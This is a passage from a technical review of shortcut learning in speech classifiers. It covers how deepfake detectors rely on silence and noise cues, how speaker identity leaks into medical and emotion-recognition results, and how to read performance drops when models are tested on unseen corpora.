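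An equal error rate near 100% means that the detector scores almost every fake as more genuine than almost every genuine recording, so reversing its answers would make it nearly perfect. Swapping the white noise raised both detectors' error rates to nearly 100%. Noise alone explains only a small part of this, because AASIST's error rate was only 14.71% when both classes had noise in the test and neither had it in training. Most of the remaining 85 points must come from the link between noise and label that it learned in training.

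The µ-law rows show that the GMM used the quantisation as a cue and AASIST did not. This quantisation, used in digital telephony, rounds the waveform to 255 levels. The GMM's error rate rose to about 80% when the cue was swapped, while AASIST's stayed near 2% in every condition. RawBoost may have made AASIST less sensitive to the cue, since the noise it adds can hide rounding errors. Loudness had almost no effect on the GMM and only a small effect on AASIST. The target loudness varied at random over 18 decibels, so the modified recordings may not have stood out.

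A planted cue matches the label in every training recording, which accidental cues seldom do. The experiment therefore shows what a detector will learn from a perfectly reliable cue, not what it has learned from the original data. In a more direct test of the latter, the researchers trained the GMM on unmodified recordings and then applied MP3 compression to one class of the test recordings. Compressing only the genuine recordings raised the GMM's error rate from 7.92% to 61.26%, and compressing only the fakes lowered it to 4.01%. The GMM had come to score compressed speech as fake, even though no one had planted a cue in its training data.

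### A linear model of the scores

An error rate doesn't reveal which class's scores moved. Both studies therefore fitted a linear model to the scores from the unmodified, kept and swapped conditions:

s = μ + d·y + β_g Δ_g + β_f Δ_f + ε

Here s is a test recording's score, and y is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for a fake. Δ_g is 0 if the test recording got the same treatment as the genuine training recordings and 1 if it didn't, and Δ_f does the same for the fake training recordings. The fitted coefficients have equal size and opposite sign, β_f = β and β_g = −β. A recording treated like the genuine training data therefore gains β, and one treated like the fakes loses β. The average genuine score exceeds the average fake score by

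- d when nobody modifies anything,
- d + 2β when the cue is kept,
- d − 2β when it is swapped.

The researchers scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. For the GMM with white noise, d is 0.120 and β is 0.533, so the gap between the classes is 1.19 with the cue kept and −0.95 with it swapped. For loudness, d is 0.806 and β is only 0.002. For a light version of AASIST with zeroed non-speech, d is 2.141 and β is 0.089. The gap is still 1.96 with the cue swapped, so other differences between genuine and fake speech affect this model's scores far more than the planted cue does.

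The model predicts the direction of the effects correctly but can be far off on their size. If the scores are normally distributed, the equal error rate is Φ(−gap / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ² is the residual variance. For the GMM on unmodified data, the white-noise fit gives a gap of 0.120 and a residual variance of 0.771, which imply an equal error rate of 47%, but the measured rate was 7.92%. The fit must use one value of d for all conditions and assumes that keeping a cue helps exactly as much as swapping it hurts.

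The full version is a mixed-effects model, which also includes random offsets for groups of recordings. Sahidullah and colleagues applied it to the original data, with an offset for each speaker and each synthesis method. They replaced Δ with a measured property such as the proportion of non-speech, expressed as a log-likelihood ratio that is high when the value is typical of genuine recordings. If AASIST relied on silence, its scores should rise with the ratio for non-speech, whether the recording is genuine or fake. They rose by 3.89 per unit for genuine recordings but fell by 1.49 per unit for fakes. Other properties that vary with silence could explain either figure.

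The study's results on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, are also observational. They come from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube. When the different-speaker pairs matched in gender and country, the equal error rate was 2.63% if the same-speaker pairs came from different videos and 0.39% if they came from the same video. In the linear model, sharing a speaker raised the similarity score by 0.534 and sharing a recording raised it by 0.171, while matching gender and matching country each added about 0.01.

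Sharing a recording therefore has about a third as much effect as sharing a speaker. But two clips from one video also share the day, the topic and the speaker's mood, and none of the different-speaker pairs came from a single recording, so the data can't show whether a shared room alone would make the model mistake two speakers for one.

### A causal graph for spoofing data

Rubio and colleagues base their distinction between shortcuts and ordinary shift on a causal graph of how a spoofing dataset comes about. It starts with the mechanism M, which is either a human voice or a particular synthesis system and determines the true class S. Three kinds of properties then shape the recording:

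- **Intrinsic traces (Z)** are what synthesis itself leaves in the signal, such as phase errors. M causes them.
- **Pipeline artefacts (C_d)** are side effects of how someone ran the system, such as missing pauses or a fixed peak level. M causes these as well.
- **Channel factors (C_i)**, such as a telephone codec, don't depend on M.

The detector converts the recording into an embedding Ẑ and uses it to make a decision. Because M causes both S and C_d, missing pauses can correlate with fake speech in a dataset with few synthesis systems, even though pauses don't make speech genuine. In this notation, the first condition for a shortcut dependency is that C_d and S are statistically dependent in the training data, and the second is that Ẑ depends on C_d given Z. Ordinary domain shift, such as a new codec for all recordings, changes the distribution of C_i. A shortcut fails when P(C_d | S)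 changes, for instance because new synthesis systems produce natural pauses.

Corpus statistics can establish the first condition. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven acoustic properties and found that those of non-speech strongly separated the classes in ASVspoof 2019. The separation was weaker in the 2021 edition and almost absent in the evaluation data of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed non-speech and normalised the level.

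Testing the second condition requires an experiment. Strictly, the condition concerns only the embedding, and the layers of WavLM show that an embedding can contain a cue that a detector barely uses. Rubio and colleagues compared embeddings before and after adding silence, but they also measured the detector's errors, which tests whether the detector uses the silence.

### Perturbing the test recordings

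They built five versions of one detector from the encoder XLS-R and a neural classifier. One version kept the encoder frozen and the others retrained it. Some used only RawBoost in training, while others used a broader mix of augmentations that included trimming the non-speech. Some also trained on ASVspoof 5. The team then changed the test recordings in three ways:

- **Non-speech:** they added four seconds of digital zeros or white noise before or after the speech.
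- **Spectrum:** they removed one frequency band or downsampled the audio to 8 kHz.
- **Energy:** they added noise throughout or changed the peak level.

They applied each change either to the fakes only or to both fake and real recordings. They measured performance with a detection cost that weighs the two kinds of error. A detector that gives every recording the same answer normally has a cost of 1. They report the relative increase δ, so the new cost is the old one times (1 + δ). For the RawBoost detector trained on the 2019 data, four seconds of leading noise gave a δ of about 65, but its original cost was only 0.004, so the new cost is about 0.27. The table converts the 2019 results to absolute costs.

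| Training | Unmodified | Leading noise, fakes only | Leading noise, both classes | 0–2 kHz removed, both classes | Noise 5 dB below speech, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, 2019 data, frozen encoder | 0.109 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.55 |
| RawBoost, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Broad augmentation, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.83 | 0.43 |
| RawBoost, 2019 data and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
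| Broad augmentation, 2019 data and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.65 |

The two RawBoost detectors with retrained encoders behave as if a long opening without speech were a sign of genuine speech. Adding such an opening to the fakes raises the detection cost, and adding one to the genuine recordings as well doesn't change it further. Rubio and colleagues conclude that adding data doesn't remove a shortcut if the new data has the same bias.

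They also conclude that the detectors with broad augmentation are fully decoupled from the shortcut, but the absolute costs are evidence against this. Leading noise raises the cost of the detector trained on both corpora from 0.26 to 0.91, the largest increase for any detector. Its cost falls when only the fakes get the noise, so it apparently treats added noise as a sign of a fake, the opposite of what the RawBoost detectors do. The version trained on the 2019 data alone is much less sensitive, but adding noise to the fakes still raises its cost by 0.09. Its cost on unmodified recordings is 0.20, not far below the RawBoost detector's cost when the shortcut is broken.

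Absolute costs also change the comparison with ASVspoof 2021. When leading noise was added to the fakes, δ for the RawBoost detector trained on the 2019 data was about 66 on the 2019 set but 0.67 on the 2021 set. Rubio and colleagues attribute the drop to the organisers' trimming of the genuine recordings. But the noise raised the cost by similar amounts, 0.26 in 2019 and 0.20 in 2021 (from 0.30 to 0.50). Most of the drop in δ comes from dividing by the higher starting cost in 2021. The trimming does have an effect when both classes get the noise. This lowered the 2021 cost to 0.24, presumably because the genuine recordings got back the kind of opening that the detector associates with them.

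Removing everything below 2 kHz made every version perform worse. Rubio and colleagues don't count this as a shortcut, because the band contains much of the speech and probably many of the intrinsic traces. As a further contrast, they use codecs. The GSM telephone codec raised the cost by 81% for the RawBoost detector and 68% for the broadly augmented one, both trained on the 2019 data. They consider such similar increases typical of domain shift. The results fit that interpretation, but a shortcut that all versions had learned would produce the same pattern.

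### Does added silence leave the evidence intact?

When perturbing the non-speech audio makes a detector worse, we can attribute the harm to C_d only if the perturbation doesn't affect Z. Changing the silence around the speech leaves Z unchanged in the waveform, but it may change the evidence that the detector receives.

Each input is 64,600 samples long, about four seconds, and the added silence takes up 64,000 of them. Rubio and colleagues don't state whether they added it before or after cutting recordings to length. If they added leading silence first and then kept the beginning, only 600 samples of the original recording, or 0.04 seconds, would remain. This is unlikely, since no detector could have kept a cost of 0.18 on so little speech. But if they added it afterwards, the inputs were about twice as long as any in training and contained far longer silences, so even a detector that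 had never used silence might do badly on them. Detectors with broad augmentation had been trained on more varied inputs, which could explain some of their stability.

Silence can also change how an encoder represents the speech next to it. Elabid and Arar compared WavLM's output for the same recordings with and without zero-padding to four seconds. At layer 4, padding changed the representation of the speech itself by 31% of its average magnitude, because the encoder's first layer normalises each channel over the entire input, including the padding. They didn't test XLS-R, which may behave differently.

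Removing silence avoids some of these problems, and Elabid and Arar combined it with a change to the training data. The table gives the equal error rates for a detector on layer 4.

| | Unmodified test audio | Trimmed test audio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unmodified audio | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained on trimmed audio | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Reliance on silence explains all four figures. If trimming mainly removed useful speech, it would hurt both detectors, but it worsened the first detector's result by 6.3 points and the second's by only 0.6. Unfamiliar audio doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference either, because the second detector never trained on untrimmed audio and still did slightly better on it.

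The results for individual synthesis methods agree with this. When both the training and test recordings were trimmed, the error rate for one text-to-speech attack based on Tacotron 2 rose from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%, while the rate for one voice conversion attack fell by about a point. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) combines several specialised classifiers in one detector and, as a check, adds another that receives only the durations of silences. The added classifier gave very strong evidence that speech from Tacotron 2 with the WaveRNN vocoder was fake, where the other classifiers had been weak. This shows how much silence can contribute to detection, but not how much another detector uses it.

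Trimming does not always remove the silence cue. Elabid and Arar cut everything more than 40 decibels below the loudest part, but silence durations in the trimmed audio still predicted the label, with an error rate of about 32–36%, compared with 19–23% before trimming. With a stricter threshold, trimming the test audio worsened performance more, by 11 to 19 points on layers 3 to 5, but it may also have removed quiet speech.

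Whatever the perturbation, a fixed decision threshold can make a shift in the scores look like a loss of discrimination. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, replaced most of the encoder's output for non-speech frames with an average from genuine silence. At AASIST's original threshold, the share of fakes it accepted rose from 4.06% to 99.99%. Its equal error rate, which allows the threshold to move, rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. Nearly all the scores had moved towards "genuine", but fakes still scored lower than real speech. Rubio and colleagues also kept the threshold fixed, so the performance losses they report combine the effects of shifted scores and lost discrimination. Equal error rates for the same perturbations would separate the two.

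### Finding cues that nobody suspected

All these experiments require the researcher to suspect a cue first. Explanation methods start from the other end and look for the parts of an input that influence a model's decision. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turned such explanations into short descriptions that a person can check. Their method has four steps:

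1. Divide a recording into segments of 0.1 seconds, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model, a random forest, estimates each segment's importance from the results.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have a language model merge the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six agree on.

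To test it, they built datasets with known biases from AudioSet, a collection of everyday sounds. In one, every clip of applause also contained laughter, while the clips of other classes were the same as in a clean version. They trained one classifier on the biased version and one on the clean version, then tested each with and without the extra sound. They scored each classifier by averaging recall for the target class and recall for the rest. The last column shows how much the biased classifier's score changed with the extra sound, minus the change in the clean classifier's score.

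| Target and added cue | Biased classifier, with cue | Biased classifier, without cue | Clean classifier, with cue | Clean classifier, without cue | Extra benefit from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 | 0.173 |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 | 0.093 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.124 |
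| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.268 |

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the biased classifier does significantly worse without the cue. Four of the five pairs met this criterion. In the fifth, the clock was another cue that was available but apparently unused. Their method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts, producing the concepts "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound".

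The wind shortcut may also be weaker than it looks. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the clean classifier also did better on the windy ones, although nothing in its training linked wind to birds. Subtracting the clean classifier's difference leaves about half of the biased classifier's 0.176 drop. With only about 50 bird clips in each test set, the remaining half could be chance.

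The concepts also need checking by ear. For applause, the clean classifier's list included "explosion" and "beep". Bolaños and colleagues attributed "explosion" to audio-language models misidentifying applause, and "beep" to music that sounded like a beep after the method had cut it up. "Crowd noise" was also on the list, but 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels, so it could be a real shortcut that nobody had planted.

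This approach suits laughter because laughter starts and stops, so silencing the segments that contain it removes the cue and leaves some of the applause. A microphone that weakens high frequencies does so in every segment. Silencing one segment leaves the effect in all the others, so no segment stands out as important. Even if the method kept the right excerpt, an audio-language model would probably describe it as "a man speaking", without mentioning the microphone. Wind falls between these two cases, which may be why only one of the six models named it.

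Staněk and colleagues saw a similar pattern in spoofing detectors. They used integrated gradients, which attributes a model's score to parts of its input, and three researchers labelled the most influential moments in 100 recordings. For one detector, these moments were short and often fell on particular speech sounds. For AASIST, the influence was usually spread across the recording, as it was for all three detectors when strong compression had degraded genuine speech. Masking gave mixed support to the labels. The researchers had described AASIST as relying mainly on non-speech, but masking the loudest speech raised its equal error rate to 17.81%, a far larger increase than masking the silence caused. They suspect AASIST was reacting to the masking itself.

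The same difficulty arises in image research. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted cues and tested three types of explanation. The explanations failed when the user didn't know what to look for, especially when the cue, such as a blurred background, wasn't a distinct object. Some also indicated a shortcut in models that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, comparing explanations from models trained with and without the cue. Bolaños and colleagues could make the same comparison, and "laughter" appeared only for the biased classifier. Outside an experiment, though, there is usually no clean version of the dataset to train the second model on.

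When a cue is constant throughout a recording, it makes more sense to change the entire recording. For example, Ewert and colleagues' voice-disorder detector lost more than 12 points of recall when they passed the test recordings through the measured response of one phone. This shows only that the detector is sensitive to the phone. To test whether it had learned to associate a phone with a diagnosis, a researcher could first give patients and controls the same phone response in the test recordings, then swap the responses the two groups had in training, as Shim and colleagues did with noise.

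## What do tests on unseen speakers and unseen datasets show?

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without suspecting a particular cue. They test a model on speakers, rooms or corpora that were absent from training, where cues specific to the training recordings stop working. The way they split the data determines which cues those are.

| Split | What is new in the test | What training and test still share |
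|---|---|---|
| Random, by recording | The recording | Voices, sessions, rooms, microphones, sentences, processing |
| Speaker-disjoint | The people | Rooms, microphones, sites, processing, speaking task |
| Speaker- and session- or site-disjoint | The people, and the day or place of recording | Protocol, language, label definition, often processing |
| Leave-one-corpus-out | People, place and protocol, often also language | Whatever the corpora happen to have in common |

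A speaker-disjoint split still lets a model recognise the room. If the data are split only by session, the model can recognise the voices of people who come back on another day.

Even a left-out corpus may not be new to the model. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark of emotion recognition with speech language models, notes that the training data of one such model, AF3, already included IEMOCAP and MELD, two of the four corpora in the benchmark's cross-corpus tests.

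### When each speaker has one label

In most medical corpora each person has a single diagnosis, so a model can predict the diagnosis by recognising a voice from training. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this helps in the depression corpus DAIC-WOZ. They built two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each and tested on the same 714 segments from 38 people. The first training set contained no speech from these people, while the second included 714 segments from other parts of their interviews.

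A retrained wav2vec 2.0 classifier was 58.74% accurate with the first training set and 97.65% accurate with the second. Giving every segment the same answer would probably be 54.76% accurate, because another of the team's classifiers scored exactly that with both training sets, and its F1 score also fits this pattern. The first result is only about four percentage points higher, so the classifier had learned very little that applied to new speakers.

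Since the test segments and the amount of training data stayed the same, the overlap must have caused the gain. But each participant gave only one interview, so the two parts shared a session as well as a voice. The classifier could have recognised the room or the microphone level.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, found a smaller effect in a widely used Parkinson's dataset with six or seven recordings from each of 32 people. The AUC was 0.892 when they split by recording and 0.693 when they split by person. They also predicted symptom severity in a second dataset, which had about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients. The model explained about 10% of the variance when they split by recording, but when they split by person it did no better than predicting the average severity for everyone.

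GroupKFold, a function in the popular software library scikit-learn, assigns people to folds by the number of their recordings, so shuffling the recordings first doesn't change the folds. A study that reports ten repetitions may therefore have used the same division of people every time.

### How knowing the speaker helps with emotion

In emotion corpora, by contrast, each actor usually performs every emotion, so recognising the actor is almost no use by itself for predicting the emotion, but it helps to interpret other cues, such as pitch. Suppose one actor speaks at 110 Hz when neutral and 160 Hz when angry, and another at 160 Hz when neutral and 230 Hz when angry. If all four cases are equally common, pitch alone allows 75% accuracy, because 160 Hz could be either emotion. The actor's identity alone allows 50%, which is chance, and the two together allow 100%. A model that has learned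 these two actors' habits can't use them to interpret the pitch of a third actor.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, audited seven models from five published papers. They trained each model twice on each of three corpora of acted speech, first with a random split, as most of the papers had done, and then with a test set of speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives the accuracy in percent on both tests. Guessing would give 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the other two corpora.

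| Model | RAVDESS (24 speakers) | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | SAVEE (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepino, frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| EmoFormer | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Ahmed A | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Ahmed B | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Ahmed C | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |
| Li, recurrent network | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
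| Kumar, vision transformer | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |

The losses range from 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. A small loss can also mean that a model never learned much, which is how Baah-Mensah and Owusu explain the Kumar model's small loss. They tested only EmoFormer on a fourth corpus, EARS (107 speakers), and it fell from 80.4% to 49.6%.

The audit attributes most of the published performance to "speaker recognition, not emotion recognition". This is too strong, because a model that recognised only the actor would score close to chance on emotion. The Pepino model fits the pitch example better. Its original paper kept test speakers out of training and reported 75.7% on RAVDESS, but 84.3% when it normalised each speaker's features by that speaker's own statistics. The higher figure is about what the audit got when it included the test speakers in training. Adjusting for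 how a speaker sounds on average may therefore help a model as much as training on that speaker.

The speakers do not account for all of the loss. The EmoFormer and Ahmed papers added pitch-shifted, stretched or (for Ahmed) noisy copies of recordings before splitting the data, so altered copies of a test recording could end up in training. The audit apparently did the same for its random split but not for its strict one. These four models lost 29 to 63 points, and the three without such copies lost 7 to 31. EARS has 749 clips, seven for each of its 107 speakers, which suggests one clip per emotion. If so, any training example of the same speaker expressing the same emotion was a copy of the test clip.

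Holding out one SAVEE speaker for testing and another for validation also leaves only two for training. A model trained on two people could fail to learn what anger sounds like even if it never used speaker identity.

### From a second take to a new corpus

Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, took several of these steps with one method. They trained logistic regressions to detect Parkinson's disease from eGeMAPS features and the output of nine frozen encoders, using Spanish, German and Czech corpora. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall for patients and recall for controls. Their baseline was a test within one corpus, with no speaker in both the training and test sets.

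- When the test speakers' second take replaced the first, the score fell by 1.9 points on average.
- When the test came from a different group of Spanish speakers in noisier or cleaner conditions, it fell by 12.5 points.
- When the test came from another corpus in another language, it fell by 16.3 points.

These average drops cover different speaking tasks and corpora, and the drop of 12.5 has a standard deviation of 14.3 across classifiers and tasks. The 4-point difference between them is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a new language lowers performance beyond the effect of a new recording condition.

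On rapid syllable repetition, the eGeMAPS classifier lost 59 points in one direction between the clean and noisy Spanish recordings. Since it can't have started above 100%, it ended at 41% or lower, below the 50% expected from guessing. Losing useful information would only bring a classifier down to chance, so falling well below chance requires either bad luck or a cue that now points to the wrong class. eGeMAPS includes loudness and spectral features that depend directly on the recording conditions.

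### Results on unseen corpora

*Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pretrained encoders on five corpora of acted speech, using only the five emotions that all the corpora share. The best encoder was TRILLsson, which is specialised for how people speak rather than what they say. The table gives TRILLsson's percentage accuracy with a small convolutional classifier.

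| Trained on | CREMA-D (English) | RAVDESS (English) | Emo-DB (German) | MESD (Spanish) | AESDD (Greek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 79.7 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 51.7 | 67.9 |
| RAVDESS | 62.2 | 96.4 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Emo-DB | 54.8 | 72.4 | 98.7 | 55.6 | 73.9 |
| MESD | 49.7 | 48.7 | 58.0 | 88.9 | 63.0 |
| AESDD | 53.2 | 69.5 | 91.1 | 53.3 | 93.4 |

The average is 91.4% within a corpus and 63.5% across corpora. Phukan and colleagues don't state that their folds separate speakers, so new speakers, rather than a new corpus, may cause some of this gap. (The two values of 72.4 agree to two decimals in both accuracy and F1, so one may be a copying error.) Results can be much lower on less similar corpora. *SETEAB* (2026) reports that the best model it compares averages 37.53% over all transfers between IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE.

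In language identification, systematic tests began around 2020. Abdullah, Avgustinova and colleagues trained networks to tell six Slavic languages apart in *Cross-Domain Adaptation of Spoken Language Identification for Related Languages* (2020). The networks were right at least 95% of the time on speech from the same corpus they were trained on. Those trained on read speech scored 38% to 43% on radio broadcasts, and those trained on radio scored 51% to 54% on read speech, where chance was 17% in both cases.

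Ukrainian had the lowest F1 score, 18.6%, when the network was trained on radio and tested on read speech. Abdullah and colleagues listened to the Ukrainian read speech and found unnatural pauses and hesitations in most of it. A network trained on read speech could use these to identify Ukrainian. The network trained on radio could not learn this shortcut, and probably failed because its training data contained no speech like this.

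In *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition*, Dey, Saha and Sahidullah (2021) did the same for three corpora of Indian languages, IIITH, LDC and KGP. They kept the five languages common to all three, used different speakers for training and testing, removed silence and converted all recordings to 8 kHz. A network trained on IIITH had an equal error rate of 11.8% on new IIITH speakers and 43.3% on LDC. All six transfers between corpora had error rates between 43% and 59%, where 50% is chance.

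They then subtracted the average of each feature over a recording. The features are based on the logarithm of the spectrum, so a fixed filter, such as a microphone's, adds a constant to them, which the subtraction removes. The error rate for transfer from KGP to IIITH fell from 59% to 37%, and from IIITH to KGP from 45% to 31%. Transfers to LDC barely improved. LDC contains telephone conversations in local dialects, while KGP contains broadcast news in standard language, so the languages themselves may sound too different in the two datasets.

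Later systems' scores drop less on unseen datasets. Wang, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification*, retrained a large multilingual encoder on YouTube recordings. Their baseline scored 94.2% on YouTube, 86.7% on telephone speech, 85.6% on parliamentary speeches and 73.4% on a set of dialects and accents. It scored 95.8% on read speech, higher than on YouTube. The test sets contain different numbers of languages, so small differences between scores mean little.

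*Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* compared 17 kinds of embedding on six datasets, always testing on new speakers. Most accuracies were above 95% on a Tamil dataset and below 65% on a Slovak one, EWA, almost regardless of the embedding. The paper also tested transfer between EWA and the Spanish dataset Neurovoz, which both include speakers with Parkinson's disease. On the other dataset, the accuracy of classifiers trained on Neurovoz fell from 79.6% to 51.1%, and that of classifiers trained on EWA fell from 60.3% to 54.1%.

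### A drop without a shortcut

None of these drops proves that the models had learned shortcuts. In *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) produced large drops where no acoustic shortcut of this kind was possible. They took recordings in four languages and made versions with babble noise, wind noise or saturation. They applied each disturbance to all the languages alike, so it couldn't predict the language, and every version of the test contained the same utterances. A classifier trained on clean speech still fell from 95.3% to 73.6% on speech with wind noise.

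Between real corpora, several other things can change along with the channel.

**Language.** *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) finds that embeddings depend on the speaker's language even when people only repeat syllables, and that shifting the embeddings towards the target language improves dysarthria detection. But the languages come from different corpora, so the shift may also remove differences in recording conditions.

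The same label can mean different things in different corpora. In the corpora that *VoxEmo* compares, "angry" can mean that an actor tried to sound angry or that listeners heard anger. In Kopar and colleagues' corpora, the average time since diagnosis was 0.6 years for the German patients and 10.7 years for the Spanish patients, so the same label covers different stages of the disease.

A classifier's F1 score can change between datasets just because the proportion of patients differs. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of patients and 70% of healthy people in every dataset. Its F1 score for patients is 0.76 if half the people in a dataset are ill, but 0.36 if a tenth are. Its balanced accuracy and AUC would stay the same.

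**Calibration.** Suppose a classifier's scores average +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the threshold is 0. If the groups are the same size, accuracy is 84%. If a new microphone raises everyone's score by 2, accuracy falls to 58% because most healthy people are now above the threshold. The AUC stays at 0.92, and moving the threshold to 2 restores the 84% accuracy.

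### Comparisons that narrow down the cause

A model trained within the target corpus shows how hard that corpus is. Write S(A, B) for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. The drop then has two parts:

S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, B)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the transfer loss, which is how much worse the model does than one trained on the target. The next table shows the drop and the transfer loss, calculated from the results above and from a test in which Derrida and colleagues retrained a system for 126 languages and applied the LPC10 speech codec.

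| Task | Trained on → tested on | S(A, A) | S(A, B) | S(B, B) | Drop | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Clean → wind | 95.3 | 73.6 | 81.2 | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| Language | Babble → wind | 87.4 | 61.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| Language | Wind → babble | 81.2 | 82.6 | 87.4 | −1.4 | 4.8 |
| Language | Clean → codec | 95.6 | 61.8 | 92.2 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| Emotion | Emo-DB → AESDD | 98.7 | 73.9 | 93.4 | 24.8 | 19.5 |
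| Emotion | AESDD → Emo-DB | 93.4 | 91.1 | 98.7 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Parkinson's | Neurovoz → EWA | 79.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 | 28.5 | 9.2 |
| Parkinson's | EWA → Neurovoz | 60.3 | 54.1 | 79.6 | 6.2 | 25.5 |

About two thirds of the drop from clean speech to wind occurs because wind makes the task harder for every system. Almost all of the drop from clean to coded speech occurs because the system wasn't trained on coded speech, since a system that was trained on it does nearly as well on it as a system trained on clean speech does on clean speech. A large transfer loss can therefore also occur when the system hasn't learned a shortcut.

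For Parkinson's disease, the drop is much larger from Neurovoz to EWA than from EWA to Neurovoz. Most of the larger drop reflects how hard EWA is, so it is weak evidence that the Neurovoz classifiers relied on a shortcut. The transfer loss, however, is larger from EWA to Neurovoz. If the Neurovoz patients simply had a stronger form of the same symptoms, classifiers trained on EWA should do better on Neurovoz than on EWA, but they did worse. This is a reason to suspect that part of the 79.6% comes from something peculiar to Neurovoz, where Jouaiti and Ma could also predict the diagnosis from non-speech segments somewhat better than chance. The change from Slovak to Spanish or a badly placed threshold could also explain the worse result.

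Asymmetric transfer alone isn't enough to identify a shortcut either, because training on varied or difficult recordings may simply teach a model more. Training on wind noise prepares a model for babble much better than the reverse, and Kopar and colleagues found that performance dropped less when models trained on noisy Spanish recordings were tested on clean ones than the other way around.

Matching the labels and the prevalence removes two more explanations. Phukan et al. and Dey et al. matched the set of labels, but not how annotators assigned them. Matching the number of training speakers also helps, because a model trained on a large target corpus has an advantage unrelated to the channel.

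Researchers can isolate the effect of a shortcut by keeping the target recordings fixed and changing only the link between a cue, such as the microphone, and the label in the training data. If the score on the target rises when patients and controls in training have the same mix of microphones, the earlier link was lowering it. The unfamiliar channel, the language and the label definition can't explain the improvement, because they are the same in both tests. The pneumonia study that varied the prevalence of pneumonia at two hospitals and tested at a third used this design.

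### When a small drop is misleading

A model trained on CREMA-D scores only 0.4 points lower on Emo-DB than on CREMA-D, but a model trained on Emo-DB scores about 19 points higher on Emo-DB than the CREMA-D model does. The drop between corpora can therefore greatly understate the transfer loss when the target corpus is easy.

Two corpora can also share an artefact. In both TORGO and UASpeech, recordings of dysarthric speakers have a lower signal-to-noise ratio than those of controls. A detector that measured only this ratio could transfer from one corpus to the other with little loss in performance, and the result would look like evidence for a robust marker of dysarthria. Similarly, the silence cue in ASVspoof 2019 still worked on parts of the 2021 edition. Testing on a held-out corpus exposes a shortcut only if the cue relates to the label differently there, so the non-speech test is worth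 running on the target corpus as well.

Pooling many corpora doesn't remove this risk. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) correlates a measure of how clearly speakers distinguish nasal sounds with the severity of their dysarthria, and recalculates the result after removing each corpus in turn. The correlation is −0.55 over 829 speakers and −0.37 without LibriSpeech, which supplies 150 healthy speakers and no patients. The paper concludes that no single corpus drives the finding, because the correlation stays negative whichever corpus is removed. But this check can't show why the correlation is weaker without LibriSpeech. Removing healthy speakers narrows the range of severity, which would weaken even a genuine correlation. LibriSpeech's recording quality could also raise the measure for its healthy speakers, which would strengthen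 the correlation when they are included.

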